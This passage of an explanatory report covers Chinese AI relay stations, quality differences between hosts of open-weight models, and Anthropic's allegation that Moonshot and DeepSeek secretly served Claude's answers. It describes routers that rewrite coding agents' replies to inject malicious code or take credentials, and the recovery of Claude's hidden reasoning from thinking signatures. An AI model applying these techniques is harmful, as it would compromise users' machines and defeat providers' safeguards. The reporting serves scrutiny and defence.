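Mo Li's rule of thumb is that a relay whose costs are below a tenth of the official price is almost certainly getting its access illicitly. Mo Li competes with these sellers, but Qian and Lenhard describe similar sources: promotional credit, other people's unused allowances, discounts meant for companies or universities, subscriptions shared among many customers, and accounts paid for with stolen cards, which can cost the relay almost nothing.

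Shared subscriptions are the main reason a low price may not indicate a swap. AI companies charge a flat monthly fee for plans that allow far more use than the same money would buy by the token. Qian gives the example of a $200 plan that a relay divides among several customers, and Mo Li said that one account had served dozens of people in a day. A relay using such plans could charge a small fraction of the official price, serve the genuine model every time and still make a profit. The earlier break-even calculation applies only to sellers who pay the list price, which these operators seldom do. A very low multiplier is therefore better evidence of improper access than of a swapped model.

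Operators may also make money by selling their customers' conversations. Records of coding work are useful for training other models because they contain long chains of problem-solving and answers that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers told Qian that the real profit comes from selling these records and that cheap access is mainly a way to attract customers. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, also told *China News Weekly* that some people package and sell them. Qian says that nobody has verified whether operators do this systematically, or who the buyers are.

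### What is known about swapped models

The audits in the previous section are still the best measurements, but they provide only limited evidence about this market. Zhang and colleagues tested only three sellers, too few for a national estimate. Qian overstates their work by describing it as an audit of 17 proxies that found widespread swapping. Wu and colleagues accepted only relays that had an English interface and took credit cards or PayPal, and they sent every request from the United States. Those rules exclude most of the sellers that Chinese developers use. Fang and colleagues found that most of the suspicious endpoints were selling Claude. This would make sense if Claude is the hardest model to obtain, but they did not test that explanation.

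On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security (国家安全部), which is responsible for counter-espionage, issued a public warning about relays, *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (2026). The ministry said that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones to cut costs and raise profits. It said that some also reduce the computing power behind the answers and switch off checking functions, and that the resulting errors and poor logic can mislead users' decisions. It also warned that relays keep customers' data and sometimes sell it to AI companies, that some plant malicious code, and that some send personal, commercial or even state secrets abroad without the required security assessment.

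The notice has some weight because it comes from a ministry that could have investigated relays from the inside. But it names no relay or model, gives no figures and does not explain how the ministry learned of the swaps. The ministry also has other reasons to discourage Chinese users from sending data to foreign models. The notice is evidence that some relays swap models, but it can't be used to estimate how many do.

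Complaints are much more common than either measurements or warnings. Chinese users accuse relays of "watering down" models or serving "dumbed-down" ones, usually after poor results on a difficult task. As Qian describes it, the typical suspicion is that a relay sends requests for Claude Opus 4.7 to a smaller Claude model or to a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen. Customers have no straightforward way to prove this, and the real model also sometimes fails at difficult tasks.

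People in the trade make similar accusations. Shao lists swapped models among the common grey practices. An operator whom *China News Weekly* calls Tang Ke said existing relays were "not quite clean" and promised that a new, officially authorised platform would cost more but would not adulterate its models. One advertisement offered "pure-blood Claude" at a multiplier of 0.07. Sellers probably advertise purity because buyers worry about it, but both the advertiser and Tang Ke have a commercial interest in making these claims.

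Hanzhi Liu observed that some relays that claimed to use a particular official model returned answers whose format, error messages and metadata differed from those of the official interface. Liu told the magazine that this does not necessarily indicate a problem, but does show that the relay is doing more than passing messages along. Converting one company's message format into another's would also cause such differences.

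### The Shanghai case and the crackdown

The best-known police case concerns how a relay got its access. In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known as Guapi posted a closing statement on a technical forum. According to *China News Weekly*, he wrote that Shanghai police had held him for 37 days for unlawfully obtaining access to AI models, and that he was on bail and expected to be convicted. He said he had given up his proceeds and still had a fine to pay. He also said the relay had made no money and he could not refund his customers' balances.

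Neither the statement nor the press coverage mentions swapped models, so the case is not evidence that the relay substituted them. Guapi's customers may well have been getting the genuine Claude or GPT through accounts he had no right to use. Most of the information about the case also comes from Guapi himself. An August 2026 commentary in TMTPost (钛媒体), *AI中转站的生死一梦*, adds that his monthly turnover passed 50,000 yuan within three months. It dates the arrest to May, which can't be right if he had already spent 37 days in custody when he posted the statement that month.

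Other operators could face similar charges. Shao said a court might treat bypassing a foreign company's access controls as intrusion into a computer system, or as supplying tools for it. She estimated that the operator of a medium-sized relay, with monthly turnover of 500,000 yuan and more than 10,000 users, could face three to seven years in prison.

The ministry's notice coincided with a national campaign by China's internet regulator against abuses in AI services. MLex, in *China turns AI scrutiny to gateways connecting users to models* (2026), took the notice as a sign that Beijing was extending its attention from AI developers to the businesses that connect users to their models. Some suppliers reacted quickly, including Tang Ke's wholesaler, which began requiring an internet business registration from anyone who wanted to resell its access. TMTPost reported that by mid-August the authorities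 had closed a number of relays and taken criminal measures against some operators.

People in the trade told TMTPost that 60% to 70% of the relays that could be found online in May had disappeared within three months. This rough estimate has no published method and is hard to reconcile with Team Cymru's count of more than 80,000 servers in September. They could both be true, because the estimate covers public websites that disappeared and excludes new ones, while the scan counted servers, many of them outside China. The server total may also have grown partly because the researchers got better at finding them. TMTPost also reports that many small relays last only one to three months even in normal times, then return under a new name. The available figures therefore do not show that the crackdown has shrunk the market.

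### Malicious code and stolen keys

Many customers use relays to run coding agents, programs that let a model edit files and run commands on the developer's computer. The agent acts on instructions in the model's reply, and a relay can rewrite that reply before it arrives. This is more dangerous than a poor answer because a changed command can install software or copy passwords.

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers, their term for relays and similar services. They bought access to 28 from Taobao, the second-hand marketplace Xianyu and shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. One paid router and eight free ones, about 2% of the total, inserted malicious code into replies. Two routers attacked only under certain conditions, so a short test could easily have missed them.

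The researchers also sent bait through the routers, including login keys for Amazon's cloud that would reveal any attempt to use them. Seventeen routers touched those keys. One router took cryptocurrency from a wallet after the wallet's private key passed through it. *China News Weekly* put the loss at $500,000, but the paper's abstract gives no amount and describes the key as the researchers' own.

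The researchers ran two further experiments with decoys. In one, they deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which other people used to generate 100 million tokens. In the other, they set up poorly secured services, which attracted traffic totaling 2 billion billed tokens. That traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking for permission. The 99 credentials and 401 sessions came from the decoys, although *China News Weekly* presents them as results from the 400-odd relays. The findings suggest that the operator of an apparently harmless relay can unintentionally hand customers' secrets to a stranger by taking access from an unknown source.

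Wu and colleagues found less evidence of malicious behavior in their 20 English-language relays than the Santa Barbara study found in its routers. They asked for code and installation instructions and confirmed no malicious additions in 3,332 replies. Four relays returned tool calls, which are requests for the customer's software to take an action, even though the researchers had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the test. The researchers' prompts were short and contained no passwords or keys, so they would not have triggered an attack that waits for a valuable target. The choice of sellers could also explain the difference, since most of the malicious routers in the Santa Barbara study were free.

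Honest operators can also be victims. In March 2026, attackers released two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used program for routing requests to models. These versions collected login details and cryptocurrency wallets from the machines they were installed on.

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that developers can run on their own machines: a filter that blocks any action the developer has not allowed, a screen for unusual replies, and a log that nobody can alter. These can limit the damage from a changed command but would do little to reveal a swapped model. The study did not test which models the routers served.

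### What customers lose

The most visible loss is prepaid money. Relays sell balances that customers use up over time, and a customer can lose the remainder when an AI company closes the accounts behind the relay or the operator disappears. TMTPost reports that customers rarely recover these balances. Guapi's customers lost money even though police had identified the operator, because he repaid far less than their balances.

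Customers can also pay for tokens they never used. TMTPost describes operators who record 10,000 tokens as 20,000 or 30,000. Some extra charges have a more innocent cause. AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation. A relay that keeps moving customers between accounts loses this discount, so customers pay the full rate for the same text each time. Qian notes that an outsider can hardly tell this from deliberate padding. Either way, the finished work can cost much more than a low multiplier suggests.

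A customer who has sent source code, a contract or a password through a relay can change the password but can't get the code or the contract back. The loss of private data may also harm people who never chose to use a relay, such as clients whose contracts a small company asked the model to summarise.

Relay customers seldom have anyone to complain to. They may know the operator only by a nickname, and the AI company has no agreement with them and does not want them using its models. The ministry advises people who notice strange charges or results to stop using the relay, change their passwords and keep the evidence, but the hotline in its notice is for reporting threats to national security. Consumer law may offer more help, but customers would still have to find the defendant to bring a claim.

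### The case for relays

The ministry also recommends authorised platforms, which is sensible advice for someone who wants a Chinese model. But developers in mainland China who follow it have to do without Claude and GPT because, as Shao points out, neither has a lawful sales channel there. Many students and small companies could not afford the official price even if they were allowed to pay it.

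Some operators say they provide the models they advertise. Mo Li started a relay because most of the others seemed unreliable, and argues that sharing an account among customers is legal, but faking registrations or using stolen cards is not. Anthropic may disagree about the sharing, but this argument is about how operators get access, and an operator who breaks a supplier's rules can still give customers the right model. Other developers have built relays for their own use, partly to keep their data away from strangers, and published the instructions.

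Lower official prices may draw more customers away from relays than police action does. DeepSeek has permanently cut the price of its V4-Pro model by three-quarters, to 6 yuan per million output tokens. Hanzhi Liu expects relays to survive, but thinks that those that offer only a low price will struggle and that customers will care more about security, stability and legal compliance.

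## The same open model at different hosting companies

The weights of DeepSeek's models, Meta's Llama, Moonshot AI's Kimi and other open-weight models are public, so any company with enough chips can run them and sell the answers. Hosts don't need borrowed accounts or stolen cards. They compete on price and speed, and they can improve both by changing how they run a model, so customers may find a dozen versions sold under one name. Outsiders can check a host by downloading the official weights, running them and comparing the answers. They can't do this with GPT-5 or Claude, so the evidence about hosts is better than the evidence about resellers.

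### How quantization works

A weight can take 65,536 values when stored in 16 bits but only 16 when stored in 4, so the host has to round. In a simple method, the host divides the weights into small groups and picks a step size for each group so that −7 to 7 steps cover the group's range.

Suppose a group contains the weights 0.31, −0.52, 0.07 and 1.40. The largest is 1.40, so the step is 1.40 ÷ 7 = 0.2. Dividing each weight by 0.2 and rounding gives 2, −3, 0 and 7. The host stores these four integers and the step. When the model runs, the software multiplies each integer by 0.2 and gets 0.4, −0.6, 0 and 1.4.

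The model multiplies its weights by incoming numbers and adds up the results. If all four incoming numbers are 1, the original weights add up to 1.26 and the rounded ones to 1.2. The errors partly cancel, which helps explain why a model with billions of rounded weights still writes sensible text. But the rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. Where two tokens were almost tied, the model may now pick the other one, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice, so a long answer has more chances to go wrong.

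A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, which requires two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At 4 bits per weight, it takes 35 gigabytes, or about 39 if every 32 weights share a 16-bit step size. One chip can then hold the whole model and have about half its memory free for customers' conversations. The model also answers faster because the chip reads less data for each token.

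Some developers publish 4-bit weights themselves, so a host that runs those models at 4 bits is running exactly what the developer released. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking further at 4-bit precision so it could adapt to the rounding. According to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*, this roughly doubled its output speed and reduced the file to 594 gigabytes, compared with 1 terabyte for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b also comes mostly in a 4-bit format.

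### Other reasons why hosts differ

Two hosts with identical weights can give different answers. Before a conversation reaches a model, software formats it with a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes running Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The program left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model continued the conversation's text instead of answering. In other requests, an empty message reached the model as a fragment of computer code.

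Tool calls add another point of failure, because the host's software has to find each call in the model's output and convert it into a form the customer's program can read. Kimi K2 is supposed to label calls in the format "functions.search:2". When it wrote only "search:2", vLLM's parser crashed and discarded an otherwise valid call. In the engineer's first test, only 218 calls got through, compared with almost 1,300 on Moonshot's own service.

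Hosts also limit how much text a model can read or write. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, the research organisation Epoch AI reports testing several open models at different hosts. SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off below their advertised limits, even when the testers requested more. This matters most for reasoning models, which may run out of room before they reach an answer.

Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how the model picks among likely tokens. A host may choose a default temperature that doesn't suit the model, or ignore the one the customer sets. Finally, computers round as they add, so the order of a sum can change its result. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips that divide the work differently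 add in different orders. Epoch AI describes the effect of such hardware arrangements as measurable but small.

| What differs | How to classify it |
|---|---|
| Weights rounded below the published precision, without notice | Substitution of another version |
| The same rounding, clearly disclosed | Legitimate choice |
| Wrong chat template or broken tool-call parser | Fault |
| Lower text limit | Legitimate if stated, otherwise a fault or a misleading offer |
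| Different default temperature | Legitimate if the customer can change it |
| Requested setting ignored | Fault |
| Numerical noise | Unavoidable |

A host is harder to excuse if it knows about a fault and keeps selling the service without warning customers, though it is still running the model it named.

### Hosted Llama models in 2024

The first broad measurement, now mostly of historical interest, dates from the summer of 2024. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared 31 endpoints for four Llama models with the weights Meta had published, using the distribution test that the CISPA researchers later borrowed for their audit of resellers. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from the reference: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale passed every test.

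The count may be too low because the researchers accepted a match with either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of the weights, and they tested the two larger models only on continuing Wikipedia passages. They also tested the two smaller models on coding and general instructions, which exposed more differences.

Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Despite the size of this gap, the samples suggest a changed setting rather than a substituted model. Asked to continue a passage about a book, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year three times in a row, while the reference model's answers varied. A lower temperature than requested would produce such repetition without any change to the weights.

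Only two of the nine hosts disclosed changes that could affect answers. Fireworks said that it reused stored answers to similar requests, and Together said that it quantized its models. Together still passed every test, so this method does not always detect quantization. Gao and colleagues disclosed that Liang is a co-founder of Together and said they had shared nothing with any host before publication.

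### Moonshot's test of its own hosts

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 as a model for agents and soon received complaints about the model's tool calls. It responded with the *K2 Vendor Verifier*, a public test of the companies that host the model. Moonshot sends each host 4,000 requests and compares the replies with those from its own API. It has published the scoring program and half of the requests, so a host can check its own result.

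An early round scored how closely each host resembled the official API, using measures such as the number of successful tool calls and formatting errors. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI*, an automated project summary, reports scores of 99.26% for Moonshot's faster official service, 92.87% for NovitaAI, 88.83% for Fireworks, 70.49% for Nebius, and about 49% for both Chutes and AtlasCloud.

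By November 2025, Moonshot was using two measures. One is the share of tool calls that follow the format the customer specified. The other asks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the official one. It combines precision (the share of the host's calls that the official model also made) and recall (the share of the official model's calls that the host's model made too) into a figure called F1:

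F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

After repairs, vLLM had a precision of 81.96% and a recall of 85.24%, which gives an F1 of 83.57%. The model's choices are partly random, so even the official API averaged only 84% when Moonshot compared it with itself. Moonshot therefore accepts any score above 80% for this model, K2-0905, and above 73% for K2 Thinking.

Most hosts passed on F1. On K2-0905, Groq fell short at 69.52% and Nebius at 50.60%, with Nebius making only about half as many calls as the official API. On K2 Thinking, NovitaAI narrowly missed at 72.22% and Chutes scored 68.10%. Correct formatting varied more:

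| Host or software | K2-0905, correctly formatted calls | K2 Thinking, correctly formatted calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.91% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.46% |
| Chutes | 96.70% | 83.05% |
| vLLM (open-source software) | 76.00% | 87.22% |
| SGLang (open-source software) | 73.13% | 95.52% |
| AtlasCloud | 72.44% | 95.74% |
| Together | 71.96% | 84.63% |

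The two rows for open-source software are the most useful for interpreting the rest. Moonshot's own service has a component that prevents the model from calling any tool the customer hasn't listed. vLLM had no such component when the engineer tested it, and about a quarter of the calls still failed after the Kimi team had repaired the template. AtlasCloud, Baseten, Together and the Chinese host Volc all scored around 72% on K2-0905, close to the two open-source programs, so they were probably running similar software without the safeguard. The failed calls would break a customer's agent whatever the cause, but the scores are weak evidence that any of these hosts had used different weights.

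A host's score can also vary from model to model. DeepInfra had a perfect score on one Kimi model and one of the lower scores on the other.

Moonshot sells access to Kimi itself, so it benefits when rival hosts look unreliable. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a way to choose a host on performance as well as cost and speed, and also promotes the official API as the best place for tool calls. Anthropic has since alleged that Claude answered some Kimi requests on Moonshot's own service. The published requests make the scores easier to trust, and so does Moonshot's advice to hosts, which covers software versions, call labels and formatting and contains no accusations of cheating.

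### The wider test and a host's reply

With Kimi K2.6, Moonshot released a broader set of six tests. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many of the strange benchmark results users had reported came from wrong sampling settings. Moonshot's own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model is reasoning. The new tests first check that a host applies the required settings, then cover images, coding, tool calls and long mathematical answers. Moonshot included the mathematics because long answers expose quantization damage and memory bugs that short tests miss.

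The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each, which is practical for a host but too much for most customers. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so they can find faults before the public does, and plans to keep a public ranking.

In *The Benchmark Gap*, the hosting company Fireworks AI says it matched the official API on Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2.5, but it also describes several faults of its own. Under heavy load, about 1% of requests that needed a tool stopped while the model was still thinking. On launch day, overloaded servers returned empty replies marked as successful, so customers' programs didn't retry.

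Fireworks disagrees with Moonshot about settings. It uses the recommended temperature by default but lets customers change it, because developers expect to be able to. This seems reasonable as long as the host publishes the default, but a customer who changes the setting can't blame the host for a poor benchmark score.

### What OpenRouter enforces

OpenRouter tells customers that hosts use different levels of quantization and lets them filter hosts by level. In October 2025 it also began to act on measured quality, introducing a service called Exacto that sent tool-calling requests only to hosts with better records (Clark, 2025, *Provider Variance*). Customers had to ask for it. In March 2026 OpenRouter made a version of Exacto the default for every request that includes tools (Oliva, 2026, *Auto Exacto*).

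In the first days after OpenRouter gave less weight to price, tool-call errors fell by 88% for the Chinese model GLM-5 and by 80% for GLM-4.7, from roughly 8% of calls to about 1%. For gpt-oss-120b they fell from 5.6% to 3.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's errors fell by only 16%, but its score on a simulated airline help desk rose from 69% to 74%. These are OpenRouter's figures for its own product. They also show how often customers' tool calls had been failing before the change.

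According to OpenRouter's current *Auto Exacto* documentation, the company regularly runs a science exam and the airline test at each host and publishes the scores. A host goes to the back of the queue if its score falls more than two standard deviations below the median that hosts achieved in roughly the first 21 days of testing a model. This compares the host with other hosts, not with the developer's weights. Oliva notes that hosts differ most just after a model's release, while they are still fixing bugs. If a model enters the tests at launch, OpenRouter sets its permanent standard during this period, so a mediocre host could pass for a long time.

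The rule doesn't apply the quality ranking to requests without tools unless the customer asks for it, and sorting by price turns the ranking off. A low score moves a host down the list but doesn't remove it, and the rule doesn't require hosts to run the published precision.

### Measurements from 2026

In August 2025, soon after gpt-oss-120b came out, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared the model's performance at different hosts. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported that its scores on a mathematics exam ranged from 36.7% to 93.3%. A month later, according to Oliva, most of the difference between hosts had disappeared.

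In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a regular index of how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. The company runs the official weights on its own machines and gives that reference copy a score of 100%. It then tests each host's version on tool calls, hard academic questions and recall from long documents, with each counting for a third of the score. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, the reference copy uses the highest precision recommended for the model. For gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K3, that means weights stored largely in 4 bits, so a host doesn't lose points for using them.

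Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro had scores statistically indistinguishable from the reference's. The GLM-5.2 hosts with the tightest output limits scored half as much as the reference or less on the academic questions. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calls, compared with 37% for the reference. If such a host matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be about 86%. Artificial Analysis limits at least one of its price and speed charts to endpoints at 90% or more, so that host would be excluded.

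The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference, so short output limits and reduced reasoning seem to have lowered their scores more than small rounding errors in the weights did. A customer who checked only the advertised precision would have missed the problem.

### Is an undisclosed 4-bit copy the same model?

One view is that a model served at lower precision is still the same model, because the name refers to what the developer trained and the storage format is an engineering detail, like the choice of chip. Some results support this view. Oliva writes that OpenRouter has seen no measurable effect on tool calls from quantization alone, and that when tool calls fail, it more often finds a faulty parser. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, hosts with very different precision had almost identical median scores, and NovitaAI's 4-bit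 version beat some 8-bit ones. The view has also become more plausible because some developers publish 4-bit weights themselves.

These results are inconclusive because a loss of two or three points from rounding could easily have gone unnoticed. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. OpenRouter also depends on hosts to supply its models, although it does publish scores that reflect badly on some hosts.

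An average score can also stay the same while individual answers change. In simulations, Gao and colleagues could usually distinguish 4-bit and 8-bit copies from the original with about ten samples for each of 25 prompts. This difference doesn't mean the copies are worse, but a researcher who studies rare behaviour, or a company that has tested its product on one version, needs the same behaviour as well as the same average score.

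Much of the disagreement is about what customers should expect from a model's name. If a developer published 16-bit weights and the host rounds them to 4 bits, the host is running different weights from the ones the customer could download and check. Doing this without notice is model substitution, even if many customers would never be harmed by it. The host could avoid the problem by listing the precision next to the price. K2 Thinking was published at 4 bits, so a host running it at that precision is serving the genuine model and needs no such warning, though stating the precision would still help customers compare offers.

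A label does not guarantee quality either. The LessWrong post *Not pinning your OpenRouter provider might invalidate your…* (July 2026) reports that the most expensive endpoint for Llama 3.3 70B used 8 bits, while a cheaper one used the original 16. The post also quotes Cerebras's commitment to serve original models unmodified. Epoch AI found that Cerebras was among the hosts cutting answers short, which a host can do without changing the weights.

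### Who pays for a host's faults

An open model's developer doesn't control most of the services where people try it. Someone who gets a broken answer from an unfamiliar host will probably conclude that the model is bad. Moonshot AI warns that if users can't tell a weak model from a badly run one, trust in open models will collapse. That prediction may be too strong, since hosts fix many hosting bugs within weeks. However, reviewers publish their first scores and developers decide what to build on during those weeks.

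The LessWrong post describes how bad hosting affected a paper by Arun Jose at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Jose had reported that models sometimes write illegible reasoning. In April 2026 a blogger known as nostalgebraist revisited the experiments and found that legibility and ability varied greatly between hosts, even when the hosts appeared to use the same 8-bit precision. Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated the results and that some of the paper's conclusions no longer had good support.

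A larger sample wouldn't necessarily have helped, because OpenRouter does not assign hosts at random. In nostalgebraist's logs, OpenRouter sent 90% of one run to Nebius and 85% of another to DeepInfra under the same configuration. A researcher who ran a baseline one day and an experiment the next could mistake a difference between hosts for an experimental result. Choosing one host and recording its name reduces this risk, although that host can still change its setup.

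Small error rates add up when an agent has to complete many steps. If each step has an independent 8% chance of failing, an agent gets through 20 steps without an error only 19% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it does so 82% of the time. Agents can often retry, but only if they detect the failure. In a discussion of *Kimi vendor verifier* on the forum Hacker News, one commenter complained that 20% to 30% of Kimi's attempted tool calls on Amazon Bedrock ended the conversation with no output at all. Nobody in the discussion confirmed the figure.

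*Your model isn't bad at tool calling. Your serving stack is*, by LiveKit, which sells software for voice agents, describes agents that read the tool call aloud to the caller instead of carrying it out. According to LiveKit, the same model can score 100% at one endpoint and 0% at another. A business with this problem may pay for a more expensive closed model when changing hosts would have been enough.

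## Kimi and DeepSeek requests that Anthropic says Claude answered

On 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly using Claude to answer some of their own customers. Resellers who swap models usually substitute a cheaper one. Here the alleged substitute was mostly Claude Opus, a strong and expensive model made by a rival, so some customers may have received better answers than they paid for. They would still have been wrong about which model they were judging and which companies could read their files.

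### The allegation

In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Moonshot of passing customers' Kimi requests to Claude and showing the replies to people who thought they were using Kimi. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests over one ten-day period, the vast majority of them sent to Opus. They came through a proxy service (another name for a relay station) that used 5,380 accounts Anthropic calls fraudulent. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

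That is about 30,000 requests a day, but only five or six per account. An ordinary developer can send that many, so volume alone would not have made any one account look suspicious. Anthropic does not say when the ten days were or estimate what share of Kimi's traffic the requests made up.

DeepSeek's alleged forwarding was more selective. Developers can often use one company's coding agent with another company's model. Anthropic says that DeepSeek searched incoming requests for text that revealed an outside agent, such as OpenCode or Anthropic's Claude Code, tagged the customers who were using one, and sent requests from selected tagged customers to Claude Opus. If so, the substitution was partial and aimed at coding-agent work, so someone who tested DeepSeek by typing questions into its chat window would probably not have noticed it.

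Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of misuse, but accused only these two of answering customers with Claude. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) does not make this distinction and describes all seven as relaying customer requests. Xiaomi, for example, allegedly saved its customers' conversations with its own MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to make training data. Those customers lost control of their data, but Anthropic found no sign that they received Claude's answers, so the Xiaomi case is not model substitution.

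| Company | Model that answered customers, according to Anthropic | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Claude, for some requests | Over 23 million, May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Claude, for some users of coding agents | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Xiaomi's own | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April 2026 |
| Alibaba | No allegation of forwarding | Over 151 million, May to July 2026 |

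The totals cover all exchanges that Anthropic considers part of each company's effort to copy Claude, and may include many that did not answer a customer's request. Anthropic gives only one count of forwarded customer requests for Moonshot, almost 300,000, and none for DeepSeek.

### Distillation and forwarding

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The trainer sends the teacher a large set of prompts and saves the answers. The student then works through each answer and assigns a probability to every token the teacher wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

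L = −Σ log P_student(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the teacher's answer, and the sum runs over the whole answer. If the student gives a probability of 0.1 to a token the teacher wrote, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss, using natural logarithms. If training raises the probability to 0.6, the token adds only about 0.5. After many such adjustments, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written, even for new prompts, and no longer needs the teacher.

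Distillation is common and often legitimate. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat research, told Bloomberg that Anthropic uses distillation to improve its own models. It also notes that DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and lets others distil R1. Anthropic objects to large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission.

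A teacher model's reasoning is especially useful for training because it contains the steps that led to the answer. Anthropic tries to protect Claude's reasoning by withholding the raw text. It sends the customer a code called a thinking signature, which its servers use to look up the reasoning when the conversation continues. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these codes, opened new conversations and got Claude to convert the codes back into the full reasoning.

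If Kimi was trained on Claude's answers, it still generates its own, so selling them under the Kimi name is not model substitution, however Moonshot obtained the training data. When Moonshot forwards a request to Claude, the customer gets Claude's answer under the Kimi name. A customer who downloads Kimi's weights gets whatever the model learned from Claude, but can't use them to reproduce Claude's answers to forwarded requests.

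### Why a company might do both

Anthropic's explanation is that the labs forwarded requests to collect training data. Real customers supply problems that a research team might not think of.

Live requests from coding agents are even more useful. An agent runs a command, gets an error message and sends it back to the model, which chooses the next step. To record how Claude handles such a task, a lab needs a project for Claude to work on. Xiaomi allegedly used Claude to reconstruct developers' working environments from saved conversations. A lab that forwarded live requests would already have the real environments. This may be why DeepSeek picked out customers who used coding agents.

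Forwarding could also make the product look better, or let a company serve more customers than its own chips could handle. Anthropic offers no evidence for either motive. At Opus's list price, the cost would probably outweigh these benefits, but it might not at relay-station prices.

### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic runs Claude, the alleged substitute, so it can see what the auditors of resellers could not: the requests that arrived, the accounts that sent them and Claude's answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which made an earlier set of accusations, Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, in some cases with help from other companies. It says it has high confidence in its September attributions too.

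Anthropic can't see what appeared on a Kimi customer's screen, but it might have inferred this from later messages, because a chat program normally resends the earlier conversation with each new request. If customers responded to something Claude had just written, Moonshot must have shown it to them. Anthropic does not say whether it relied on this kind of evidence.

Identifying the sender is also difficult when several companies use the same proxy networks. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account by itself doesn't identify the company behind a request. Outsiders can investigate the web domains and server addresses that Anthropic published for a network of fake dating apps, but Anthropic published nothing similar for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

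Outsiders who saved answers from Moonshot's service at the time might still be able to test part of the claim by comparing them with answers from the published weights of the same Kimi version. *Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is* describes a shared conversation from before Anthropic's accusation in which Kimi replied "I'm Claude." This is much weaker evidence than such a comparison could provide, because forwarding requests to Claude would explain the reply, but so would training Kimi on Claude's answers.

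Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute because it competes with both companies. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as leading supporters of a US investigation into distillation. Critics can also point out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books to train its models (Fortune, 2026). The settlement may reduce sympathy for Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether Kimi's customers received Claude's answers.

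Anthropic's accusation is more credible because the company did not also accuse Xiaomi of serving Claude to its customers, which would have strengthened its case against Chinese labs, and because it admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its own controls. The evidence that Claude answered some Kimi customers is therefore fairly strong, even though it comes only from Anthropic's unpublished records. The DeepSeek claim is harder to assess without a count of the requests.

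It is less certain that Moonshot kept the rerouting from its customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded the requests "silently", but also that it doesn't know whether Moonshot told customers. It says DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. If Moonshot did clearly warn customers that Claude might answer, the substitution was disclosed.

Such a warning seems unlikely. Anthropic doesn't allow companies in China to use Claude, so a public notice would have revealed the violation. Anthropic assessed that one Kimi user in its examples, who uploaded surveillance data, was probably linked to the Chinese military. It is hard to believe that this person knew the data was going to an American company. Moonshot's terms could have included a general clause about outside suppliers, but that would not have told customers that another model was answering.

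### The responses and the Chinese inquiry

林 reports that Moonshot declined to comment when Bloomberg asked about the allegation, and that DeepSeek did not reply to a request sent outside business hours. According to Stan, neither company had commented publicly by 22 September. Their silence isn't an admission, especially since regulators were already questioning their staff.

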